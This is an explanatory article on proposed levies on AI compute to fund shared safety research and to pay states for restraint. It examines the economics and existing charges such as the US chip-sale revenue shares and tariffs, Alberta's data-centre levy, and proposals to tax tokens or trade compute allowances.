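# Levies on Compute to Fund Shared AI Safety Work and Compensate Restraint

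## What the levy and the payments are meant to do

A compute levy for AI safety would be a compulsory charge on the computing power ("compute") used to train and run AI systems, or on trade in it, with the revenue set aside to reduce the dangers of AI. Compute can be measured in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. Part of the revenue would pay for safety research that anyone could use. The rest would compensate states or companies that refrain from building or releasing a dangerous system they could have profited from.

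No compute levy of this kind exists, national or international. Governments do charge for some chips and data centres, and a tax on compute is now part of mainstream debate, but mostly for reasons other than funding safety work or restraint. In 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, linked the new interest to fears about jobs. Payment for restraint has a longer history outside AI. The fund under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, helps poorer countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals, and a few proposals for AI agreements would compensate those who hold back.

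### Why safety research goes short of money

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, evaluating their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. A published test that shows whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, works as well in Shanghai as in San Francisco, and one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's.

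Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety knowledge largely meets both conditions, while the researchers, money and chips that produce it meet neither. Whoever does the research therefore bears all of the cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit, which tempts each party to free ride by waiting for someone else to do it.

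Suppose, for example, that research costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five states, for a total benefit of 20. A state that paid alone would spend 10 to get 4, so none does. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 2.

Three of the five states would be enough to fund the programme. They would each pay 3.33 for something worth 4 to them, and the other two would get it free. A club of exactly three can hold together because if one member left, the cost would rise to 5 each for the remaining two, the programme would end, and the member that left would lose its own small gain. Members of a club of four or five don't have this reason to stay, since the others would continue the programme if any one of them left. Every state would rather be one of the two outsiders, so the research may be delayed for a long time while each holds out for others to pay.

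The example also shows when a levy is unnecessary. If the research were worth 12 to one of the five states, that state would pay for it alone and the rest would benefit. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers will fund parts of AI safety in this way. That seems plausible for a cheap programme. The case for a levy is strongest when a programme costs too much, or its benefits are spread too widely, for any one power to fund it alone.

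Companies face a version of the same problem. Harm from AI often falls on third parties and can be hard to trace to its source, which weakens a company's reason to spend on preventing it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research has high fixed costs at the start and that its results spill over to competitors. Voluntary spending can also be unreliable. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, gives the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its compute to a new safety team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. One abandoned pledge is weak evidence about an industry, but it shows that a company can withdraw such support whenever its priorities change.

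However, the label "public good" fits some kinds of safety research better than others. Blomquist and colleagues separate work such as testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response from work that also makes AI systems more capable, such as improving their reliability. Developers already have a commercial reason to pay for the second kind, and states may not want rivals to have it. A shared fund would probably add most by paying for the first kind. Even that could backfire, because a company that expects to give its results away may produce fewer of them.

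A levy addresses free riding by making payment compulsory. A legislature can impose one within its own country, but no one can impose one across countries. An international levy therefore needs a treaty, and countries may be tempted to free ride by not joining it.

### Why compute is the thing to charge

The levy base is what the collector counts and charges for, such as chips sold, kilowatt-hours or barrels of oil. An AI levy could have any of several bases. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed charging for training data and spending some of the money on safety research. But data is hard to tax because people can copy it unnoticed and at almost no cost.

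Chips are different. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can get a grip on compute:

- Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, which makes them hard to hide.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- Chips can be counted, and their speed and memory measured.
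- Very few firms make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia's share of the design market for data-centre graphics chips stood above 90% in the figures that Sastry and colleagues used, which date from 2021 to 2023.

Compute is close to a pure private good, and the levy would raise money from it to pay for a public one. A collector could in principle charge the levy at a handful of chip factories instead of auditing every AI company in the world.

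Compute is a crude measure of danger. Most data centres also run ordinary software, and an inspector who finds one still doesn't know what its chips are doing. Algorithms also improve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A system that first needed a vast cluster may later need only a modest one, and its developer would then pay a smaller levy even though the system is just as dangerous.

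*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes a tax meant to discourage harm from one meant to fund oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm has to have a base that tracks the harm closely, and its rate should approximate the damage each extra unit does to other people. A tax meant to fund oversight needs only a base that reflects the scale of the activity that creates the need for oversight, and a rate low enough to avoid needless distortion. By that reasoning, a levy on compute looks workable for raising money but doubtful as a way to discourage harm. The two purposes also conflict, because a levy high enough to make developers use much less compute would reduce its own revenue.

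Earmarking means reserving a charge's revenue by law for one purpose, as the United States does when it puts fuel taxes into its Highway Trust Fund. Faivre and Cen point out that a legislature can spend the proceeds of an AI tax on something unrelated unless they are earmarked. But earmarked money is hard to redirect when needs change, which is a drawback in a field where research priorities shift quickly.

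The law also doesn't settle who bears the cost. Economists use the term incidence for where a charge ends up after prices adjust. A chipmaker may pass a levy on to a cloud company through higher chip prices, and the cloud company may then pass it on to its customers. This affects whether states would agree to pay. If each of the five states in the earlier example owed a share in proportion to its compute, a state with 60% of the chips would pay 6 for research worth 4 to it, and would have good reason to refuse. Its loss would be smaller, and might vanish, if its companies passed most of the charge on to customers in the other four states, but its finance ministry would have to believe that before the state signed.

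### Why restraint needs separate payments

Research and restraint depend on states' contributions in different ways. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), covers paying for global public goods and mutual restraint in separate chapters. He also distinguishes goods that a single best effort can supply from those that depend on the weakest link, the state that contributes least. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. A breakthrough in verifying software needs to happen only once, and a state that paid nothing towards it does not damage the result, whereas restraint can fail if one state goes ahead.

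Restraint also has a different kind of cost from research. Research spending on salaries and chip time can be added up, but a party that holds back forgoes a gain, and only that party has a good idea of its size.

Suppose a state would gain 6 by deploying an AI system that would cause other states 10 in expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability, such as a one-in-ten chance of damage worth 100). Deployment would leave the world 4 worse off, but the state would go ahead because it would still gain. If the others pay it between 6 and 10 not to deploy, everyone is better off than under deployment. With a payment of 8, the state gets 2 more than it would have gained by deploying, and the others pay 8 to avoid an expected harm of 10. This is a side payment, a transfer that makes an agreement worthwhile for a party that would otherwise lose by it. The transfer need not be cash; Ho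 and colleagues suggest access to AI technology or computing resources as an incentive to join an agreement.

The state is paid, rather than charged 10 for the harm, because it has to agree to the arrangement. A charge would stop it just as surely, and within a country that is the textbook answer, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A government can tax a company or forbid the deployment, but no one has that power over a sovereign state, which will sign only if signing leaves it better off than staying out. Many people will find it galling to reward a state for not endangering its neighbours, and the objection has force, but without the payment the neighbours may suffer the harm.

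Paying for restraint also creates a free-rider problem. Suppose four other states would each lose 2.5 if a system were switched on. If they split a payment of 8 to keep it off, each pays 2 and comes out ahead. But each would prefer that the others pay, since all four are safe as long as the system stays off. Restraint is therefore a public good for the states that feared the harm, and this is the argument for funding the payments through a levy instead of voluntary contributions.

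The bargain also requires the state's expected gain to be smaller than the harm to the others. If the state expected to gain 12, it would not accept 10, and the others would not offer more. Military or economic advantage over a rival could easily raise the gain that high, and Ho and colleagues warn that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states unwilling to regulate it adequately. Governments may also dispute the harm, and one that puts it at 3 will not contribute to a payment based on 10.

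Even when a bargain exists, the others may pay 8 for nothing, because the state might have held back anyway, perhaps because its own engineers thought the system unreliable. Additionality is the condition that a payment changes behaviour rather than rewarding what would have happened regardless. The payers usually cannot observe whether this condition is met, so they have to estimate the chance that the state would really have deployed. If they put it at one half, their payment prevents only 5 in expected harm, which is less than the lowest price (6) that a serious deployer would accept. The more they pay above that minimum, the more confident they need to be, and a payment of 8 makes sense only if the chance exceeds 80%.

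Or the state may hold back as promised while a competitor deploys a similar system. This is leakage, the shift of a charged or restrained activity to places or actors outside the scheme. If half of the harm comes back that way, the payers have again spent 8 to avoid 5. Leakage also threatens the levy. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that an American compute tax would drive investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. This is a serious objection to a tax in one country but a weaker one to a charge that the main computing powers impose together, and Faivre and Cen expect coordinated adoption to reduce such relocation. The choice of tax base also affects leakage. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer to tax tokens, the small units of text that models process, partly because that charge applies where people use AI, wherever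 the data centre is.

Offering money for restraint can also encourage states to stage programmes so that they are paid to stop them. A state with no wish to deploy anything could spend 1 on drawing up a plausible plan and hiring some engineers, then apply to the fund. A payment of 8 would leave it 7 ahead, and a payment of 6 would still leave it 5 ahead, so lowering the payment would discourage few impostors. The fund therefore has to distinguish real programmes from staged ones. It could pay only for programmes begun before a fixed date, but that would exclude a state that becomes dangerous later.

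### Five questions for any such scheme

Oil, shipping, forests and nuclear technology have all been the subject of related levies or payments. The same five questions can be used to compare these with one another and with a levy on compute.

1. What is charged? A good base is easy to count and hard to move. Whether it also tracks the harm matters more for a charge meant to change behaviour than for one meant to raise money.
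2. Who collects? It may be a national tax office, an international body or an industry association, and the party that hands over the money may not be the one that bears the cost.
3. Who decides on the spending? Donor governments may control it, or recipients may hold half of the votes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would give developers a say: they would choose which safety projects to support, and the government would top up each project by a formula that favours many backers over a few large ones.
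4. What is paid for? Research has invoices. Restraint needs an estimate of what would have happened without the payment, and someone has to be able to check that the restraint is still in place years later.
5. What happens to those outside? They may enjoy the benefits for free, attract the business that the levy drives away, or find that staying out costs them access to something they need.

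## Charges on AI chips and data centres that governments already impose

At least two governments have put a charge on AI hardware, though neither did so to pay for AI safety work. The United States wants a share of the revenue from AI chips that go to China, and the Canadian province of Alberta has enacted a levy on the equipment inside large data centres. Both charges are too new to judge by what they have raised, but how the two governments drafted them, and how Alberta redrafted its levy, is useful evidence on how to collect such a charge and how companies might avoid it.

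### Washington's share of chip sales to China

The American charge began as a bargain over export licences. President Trump halted AI chip sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the order in August, on condition that the government received 15% of the revenue, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia modestly beats expectations, launches US$60b buyback, shares fall* (2025). The main chip affected was Nvidia's H20, a weaker model designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia's smaller rival AMD accepted the same terms, according to Lowenkron and Sasso's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025) reported Trump's statement that he had first asked Nvidia for 20% and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

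A rate agreed between two people looks more like a price for permission than a tax. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Companies therefore had no published rule on when to pay or how the government would use the money.

It is unclear how much the arrangement raised. Business Standard forecast close to $2 billion, based on projected sales of more than $15 billion for Nvidia and up to $800 million for AMD, though 15% of those sales would be nearer $2.4 billion. There was reason to doubt the forecast even then, because Beijing was urging Chinese companies not to use the H20. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* (Paoli, 2025) notes that Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for its second quarter.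 But that quarter ended in July, before the deal, so the lack of sales is evidence about the ban rather than the charge.

The deal was also open to legal challenge, because the US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) called the arrangement "legally questionable". The companies' agreement to pay would give the administration only a weak defence, because they couldn't make the sales without the licences.

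In December 2025 Trump offered similar terms for the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, and raised the government's share to 25%. A later tariff applies to the same chips without taxing exports, because customs collects it when they enter the United States. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) sets the tariff at 25% on certain advanced chips from 15 January 2026, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as targets, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

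Suppose an H200 made in Taiwan enters the United States with a declared value of $20,000. The importer owes $5,000 in duty unless an exemption applies, and the exemptions cover nearly every domestic use: American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. A chip bound for China qualifies for none of these. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. The government therefore keeps the $5,000, and the exporter still needs a licence to send the chip to China (National Law Review, 2026).

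The tariff's design makes most sense as a way to collect the 25% on H200s, although the main text of the proclamation doesn't mention China. The proclamation justifies the duty by the country's dependence on foreign chip factories, since the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires. But a tariff meant to reduce that dependence would be unlikely to exempt American data centres, which are among the largest buyers of these chips. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), summarised the measure as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Broader tariffs may follow. The proclamation raises that possibility and required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips so that the president could reconsider the duty.

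Customs offices already value goods and collect duties at the border, so this version of the charge needs no new tax authority. However, it only reaches chips that enter the United States, and a chip could be flown directly from Taiwan to China. The US government can prevent this because it also controls export licences and can refuse one to any chip that takes the direct route. A country that copied the tariff without controlling export licences would collect very little.

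Replacing the revenue share with a tariff may also have changed the amount owed. The duty is based on the chip's value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese buyer pays. If the chip in the example sold for $30,000, the $5,000 duty would be about 17% of the sale price.

The proclamation doesn't reserve the revenue for any purpose, and customs duties mostly go into the general budget. The incentive is more troubling for anyone who wants to finance restraint this way. The US government had restricted these sales as a security risk, then took a percentage for allowing them. A government that earns 25% of a dangerous trade has a reason to let it grow, and a safety fund that depended on the same revenue would too.

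### Alberta's levy on data-centre hardware

Alberta's levy is a more ordinary tax, with a statute, a formula and a return for operators to file. The province doesn't tax data-centre equipment through sales or property taxes, so it chose a charge on hardware to bring in revenue early, according to a commentary published on the legal site Mondaq when the government announced the plan in 2025. The technology minister, Nate Glubish, said that data centres "need to pay their fair share of taxes", according to CTV News. He argued in the legislature on 30 November 2026 that the levy stops foreign companies from shifting profits offshore, as reported in the Palliser Post's *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns* (2026). A multinational can often set its internal prices so that its profit appears in a low-tax country, but it can't move a building full of servers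 that way.

Alberta's levy applies to data centres with an electricity capacity of 75 megawatts or more, about the demand of a small city. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) adds together the sites of related companies, so an operator can't avoid the levy by splitting a 100-megawatt centre between two subsidiaries. A tenant that uses 10 megawatts in a shared 100-megawatt building also has to pay, according to Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud*. But two unrelated operators with separate 70-megawatt centres would owe nothing.

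The headline rate of 2% overstates the charge. The formula is:

levy = (45% of the cost of equipment under four years old + 15% of the cost of older equipment) × rate

The rate is 2% for a centre that takes all its electricity from existing supply on the public grid, and lower for one that adds new supply. At the full rate, an operator pays 0.9% of the purchase price each year for newer equipment (45% of 2%) and 0.3% for older equipment.

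The levy counts equipment available for use at the end of each year, starting on 31 December 2026. A centre that installs C$1 billion of new servers in 2026 and runs on ordinary grid power would owe C$9 million for each of the first three years and C$3 million a year after that.

The operator can subtract the levy from its Alberta corporate income tax, so its net cost depends on its profits. The table shows one year's levy of C$9 million for three versions of the same centre, in millions of Canadian dollars.

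| | High taxable profit | Low taxable profit | No taxable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax before the credit | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Levy paid | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Credit used | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Total paid to Alberta | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Credit left for later years | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The highly profitable centre pays C$20 million, the same as it would without the levy. The centre without a profit pays C$9 million more than it would without the levy. Each pays the larger of its income tax and its levy, so in any one year the levy works as a minimum tax. This fits Glubish's argument about profit shifting, since a company that reports no profit in Alberta still pays the minimum.

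An operator can carry unused credit forward for seven years but can't claim it in cash. If the centre without a profit starts to owe enough income tax five years later, it gets its C$9 million back without interest. At an interest rate of 8%, that refund is worth only about C$6.1 million at the time of the original payment. If the centre owes no tax within seven years, it loses the whole amount. *Powering The Cloud* predicts that this will happen often, because Canada lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment so quickly that a data centre can report tax losses for years. The burden would fall mainly on newer or fast-growing operators.

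The credit also limits what the province gains. From a profitable centre, it collects C$9 million from the levy and gives up C$9 million in income tax. If Alberta earmarked the levy for AI safety research, much of the money would come out of income tax that the province already spends on other things. A levy with this kind of credit needs separate accounts for gross receipts and new money, or its sponsors could claim to have funded a programme that the rest of the budget paid for.

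To stop operators from avoiding the charge by buying used servers and declaring the low price, the act scales the price of used equipment back up. For example, C$450,000 paid for two-year-old servers counts as C$1 million, roughly their price when new. The act also counts sales between related companies at market value if the price was lower.

Its treatment of electricity has been less stable. The original bill charged nothing for power that a centre generates on site and that never passes through the grid. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Amendments to Bill 12* (2025) changed this so that a centre connected to the grid would pay a rate of 1% on the share of its power that it supplied itself, while a centre with no connection would pay nothing. The Assembly's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) proposed a return to the original formula, backdated to 1 January 2026.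 If the centre in the example kept a grid connection only for emergencies and drew nothing from it all year, it would pay C$4.5 million under the 2025 amendments and nothing under the original formula.

The province would give up this money to relieve pressure on its electricity grid. By September 2025, companies had asked to connect data centres needing more than 20,000 megawatts. Alberta's peak demand is about 12,000 megawatts, and the grid operator thought it could take only about 1,200 megawatts of data centres in the near term. The province is therefore using the levy partly to push data centres towards building their own power plants. As a result, two centres with identical chips can owe quite different amounts, which would make little sense in a charge meant to follow the risks of AI.

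In late 2026 the province also narrowed the base by excluding qualifying cryptocurrency-mining equipment, again backdated to the start of the year, according to the Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta excludes qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from data centre levy calculations* (2026). An AI levy would need a similar exclusion, but this requires the tax office to check what machines are used for as well as what they cost.

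The finance minister can also agree a custom payment schedule of up to 25 years with an operator. The total must be at least what the formula in force on the day of signing would have produced, so an operator that signs early may be shielded from later increases. That protection is expensive for a government to promise in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

Before the bill appeared, The Logic (2025) reported industry executives' warnings that this "server tax" could hamper investment. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* describes a project worth more than C$13 billion as under construction, so the levy has not deterred every investor. No operator has had to pay it yet. The bill as introduced gave operators 14 months after the end of each year to file and pay, which puts the first deadline at the end of February 2028.

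### Rented chips and data centres abroad

Neither of the American charges on chips for China, the 15% share and the tariff, applied to renting the chips, which is a close substitute for buying them. A Chinese company could rent time on restricted American chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia, as Gulf News described. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, acted against this practice on 16 November 2026.

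A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it applies. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, much as related companies do in Alberta. A customer might still rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites, although chips spread out this way are less useful for training one large model.

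The rule also covers chips that have already been sold abroad. A data centre abroad that starts to serve such a customer needs permission for the new use, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

This licensing rule raises no money, but it pushes data centres to find out who owns their large customers and how much computing power each can use. A levy on the use of compute would need much the same records. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House of Representatives had passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate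 had not.

Four days after the rule came out, Trump told reporters that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries, because China "will take all of them". He had not yet told his own officials about the plan, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He named no rate, date or legal power for the tax, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). At the same event he said that he would not allow such projects at all, in which case the tax would raise no revenue.

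Only Congress can impose a tax, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* observed, and Trump's opponents had just won both chambers. The president used delegated powers for the chip tariff, but those cover imports, not a data centre in Finland. He could perhaps attach a payment to export licences for the chips inside it, as he did with the H20, but he would again face the constitutional ban on export taxes.

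If it worked, a tax of this kind would address the objection that a compute levy in one country drives data centres abroad. American companies could not avoid it by building overseas, though foreign competitors could. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that Trump had not said whether the tax would cover leased data centres. In Australia, companies that rent out space own 87% of data centre capacity, according to the industry body Data Centres Australia. If the tax applied only to centres that American companies own, they could avoid it by renting from these landlords.

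## Proposals to tax compute and AI tokens

The charges in Washington and Alberta fall on hardware. Economists and AI researchers have proposed taxing other things, such as the hours that chips run, the text that models produce or the profits of the companies that sell it. Most of these proposals aim to replace income tax that governments might lose to automation, or to save energy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead ended a 2025 paper by asking whether governments should tax graphics chips to fund safety research, but he left the question open.

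### Five things a collector could count

| Base | How to measure it | Easiest way to avoid the charge | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Invoices from a few chipmakers | Buy or rent chips abroad | Loose, because it ignores how buyers use them |
| Chip-hours | Cloud billing records | Run private machines | Closer, because it follows the scale of training and use |
| Electricity | Ordinary meters | Move the data centre | Loose, because any computing draws power |
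| Tokens sold | Sales invoices or token counts | Run an open model in-house | Partial, because it misses training and internal use |
| Company profits | Company accounts | Shift profits to a low-tax country | Very loose, because a loss-making developer pays nothing |

A charge on chip sales is paid once, before the chip is used, so a company that runs 1,000 chips all year pays the same as one that leaves 1,000 idle. Under a charge on chip-hours, the first company would pay more, but someone would have to record how many hours the chips run.

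Electricity is the easiest of the five to measure. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe an earlier proposal to tax data centres 5.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and object that it would penalise those that run on clean energy. This is a good objection to a climate tax but not to a safety levy, because the source of a data centre's electricity does not affect how dangerous its models are.

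A tax at that rate would barely affect ordinary chatbot use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts use about 850,000 kilowatt-hours, on which the tax would be $44,200 a day, or about $16 million a year. The estimate excludes training. They also cite a projection that data centres worldwide will use nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, on which the tax would raise about $52 billion. Much of that would come from companies with no connection to advanced AI.

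### What meters can record today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to working, and rates cloud billing records as usable now. To bill customers, providers already log each customer's hours of use, chip type and power consumption. A national tax office could use these records to tax rented compute. However, each provider's records cover only its own customers, and no provider has records of the chips that a company runs in its own building.

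To tax only AI, a tax office also has to distinguish it from other computing. Software that analyzes power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but only where customers had no reason to hide it. Even at that accuracy, about a third of the tax bills could go to customers who owed nothing. If 1,000 of a provider's 10,000 large jobs were AI training and the software got 5% of each group wrong, it would correctly flag 950 training jobs and wrongly flag 450 others.

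Power readings alone are even cruder. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is one five-hundredth of the capacity at which Alberta's levy starts. An inspector reading the meter of a large data centre could easily miss a training run of that size, and couldn't tell a larger one from a climate simulation.

A meter inside the chip would cover private machines as well as rented ones. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Researchers have proposed two sturdier designs:

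- Thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip would each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, much like a prepaid electricity meter. Ansari puts the extra space on an H100 at less than 1%.
- A separate guard processor in a sealed case would watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If chipmakers started in January 2027, a levy could rely on the meters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A national levy on rented compute doesn't need to wait for them, since a tax office can audit a provider's books and fine it for false returns. An international levy would probably have to wait, because governments that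 distrust each other are unlikely to accept each other's records.

### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing sales of AI tokens instead of the machines that run the models. Their token tax is a surcharge on inference, the running of a finished model to answer a request. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer buys. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business supplies to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would also be exempt.

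Because the tax is levied where the customer is rather than where the data centre is, countries with no AI industry of their own would also collect some revenue. This is a large part of the proposal's appeal to its supporters.

A tax on AI tokens would be hard to enforce. A company can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, so there is no single correct count. Many models also produce reasoning tokens that customers never see, and a company may secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A dishonest company could gain by overreporting tokens to customers and underreporting them to the tax office.

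Irwin and colleagues give the job of checking to the cloud provider that hosts the model, in three stages:

1. The provider compares the company's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider applies a norm, a standard charge based on average use for that type of model and language. An independent commission would keep the norms up to date.
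3. If the norm fails too, outside auditors get access to the model's internal workings and confirm the count.

Irwin and colleagues concede that only the third stage would work today, because the first two depend on unsolved research problems. Companies are also most likely to resist the third stage, since it exposes trade secrets. If one company both hosts and develops the model, Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on that company, so it would be checking its own returns.

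Some of this difficulty is avoidable. A tax of 10% on the customer's bill can be calculated from the invoice alone, like a sales tax. Tokens have to be counted only if the tax is a fixed sum per token, and Irwin and colleagues switch between these two versions. For example, they argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on operations because, if engineers halve the operations needed for 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half and the token tax stays the same. But if competition then halves the price of those tokens, a 10% tax on the bill also falls by half. Only the fixed sum per token, which requires the audits, stays the same.

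A company can escape either version of the tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips, because it makes no taxable purchase. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with monitoring built into the hardware. This would bring back the metering problem that a tax on sales was meant to avoid.

Smaller countries might also face retaliation. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think that a coalition with a market as large as the European Union's could withstand such pressure.

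The main weakness of a token tax as a safety levy is that it would cover only the compute used to serve paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one leading developer's compute spending went to other uses, according to the developer's 2026 accounts. The tax would miss all of that spending, including the training of new models, so a developer could build and test a dangerous system without owing it. The exemption for businesses would remove part of what remained.

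### Tradable allowances

A government could also ration the use of compute and let companies trade the rations. Bornstein and Bedi propose this system, known as cap-and-trade, to make AI more energy-efficient. It would apply only to running models, because they fear that a limit on training would harm research. Each large company would receive free allowances every year according to this formula:

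allowances = operations performed × benchmark energy use per operation × adjustment factor

Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of operations, the benchmark is 1 and there is no adjustment. Each receives 100 allowances. The efficient company uses 0.8 per unit, so it needs 80 and can sell 20. The wasteful one uses 1.2 per unit, so it has to buy those 20. If an allowance costs $1 million, the wasteful company pays the efficient one $20 million and the government receives no revenue.

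The government could instead sell all 200 allowances at that price and raise $200 million, which would make the system in effect a levy. Bornstein and Bedi prefer to give them away because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay.

They offer a proof that trading reduces the number of operations. In their model, each additional operation benefits a company less than the one before, and every operation has a running cost. Trading adds the price of an allowance to that cost. If the running cost is 0.01, the allowance price is 0.03, and the gains diminish at one plausible rate, the company cuts its operations from 10 to 5.

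But the proof treats each company's allocation as fixed, while the formula gives more allowances to a company that performs more operations. A company exactly at the benchmark would receive one new allowance for every one it used. It would then pay only the running cost of extra operations, and the predicted reduction would disappear once its allocation caught up. The scheme would limit energy per operation but not total energy use. It might save electricity, but it would do little for safety, because efficiency also makes a dangerous model cheaper to run.

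### The economists' dispute over taxing an input

The main argument against a compute tax comes from a 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under the theorem, a government with a good range of other taxes should not tax the goods that businesses use to make other goods, because such taxes lead businesses to produce less efficiently.

Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with AI for 10, all of it spent on compute, or with clerks for 12. A 30% tax on compute raises the cost of AI to 13, so the insurer hires clerks. The work now uses 12 in resources instead of 10, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed insurance policies instead, the insurer would still use AI and the government would collect revenue.

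Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a Brookings Institution working paper, argue that a tax on compute discourages investment because compute is capital that companies can keep producing. They are more favourable to taxing tokens that people buy for their own use. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that a token tax that exempts business customers is an ordinary sales tax on AI services. He adds that a tax on mobile capital tends to fall on workers, because companies invest less, which lowers wages. He also doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute without either leaving easy loopholes or taxing everything with a processor.

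The best-known supporter of a compute tax is Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics. Albrecht quotes him as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that it is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Johnson would see the insurer's switch back to clerks as the purpose of the tax. A government that can easily tax the gains from AI and pay the clerks should let the insurer automate, but keeping them employed may be worth the waste if such transfers are costly or politically impossible.

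Korinek accepts part of this argument. His earlier work with Joseph Stiglitz found that a tax on technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile when redistribution is costly. Korinek and Lockwood say that similar reasoning applies to compute, but only until human labour has lost most of its value. They also think a tax on compute could become essential in a later economy where AI systems own most of the capital and people consume little of what it produces. In their simplest model of that economy, people who value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's should take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year.

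Albrecht would correct the imbalance between how workers and machines are taxed before creating a new tax. He cites the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who observes that payroll taxes make a company with 1,000 workers pay more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) replies that Albrecht is describing the best tax for normal times. The post accepts that a compute tax is wasteful and defends it only for an emergency in which better taxes are near their limit and a government still risks a debt spiral.

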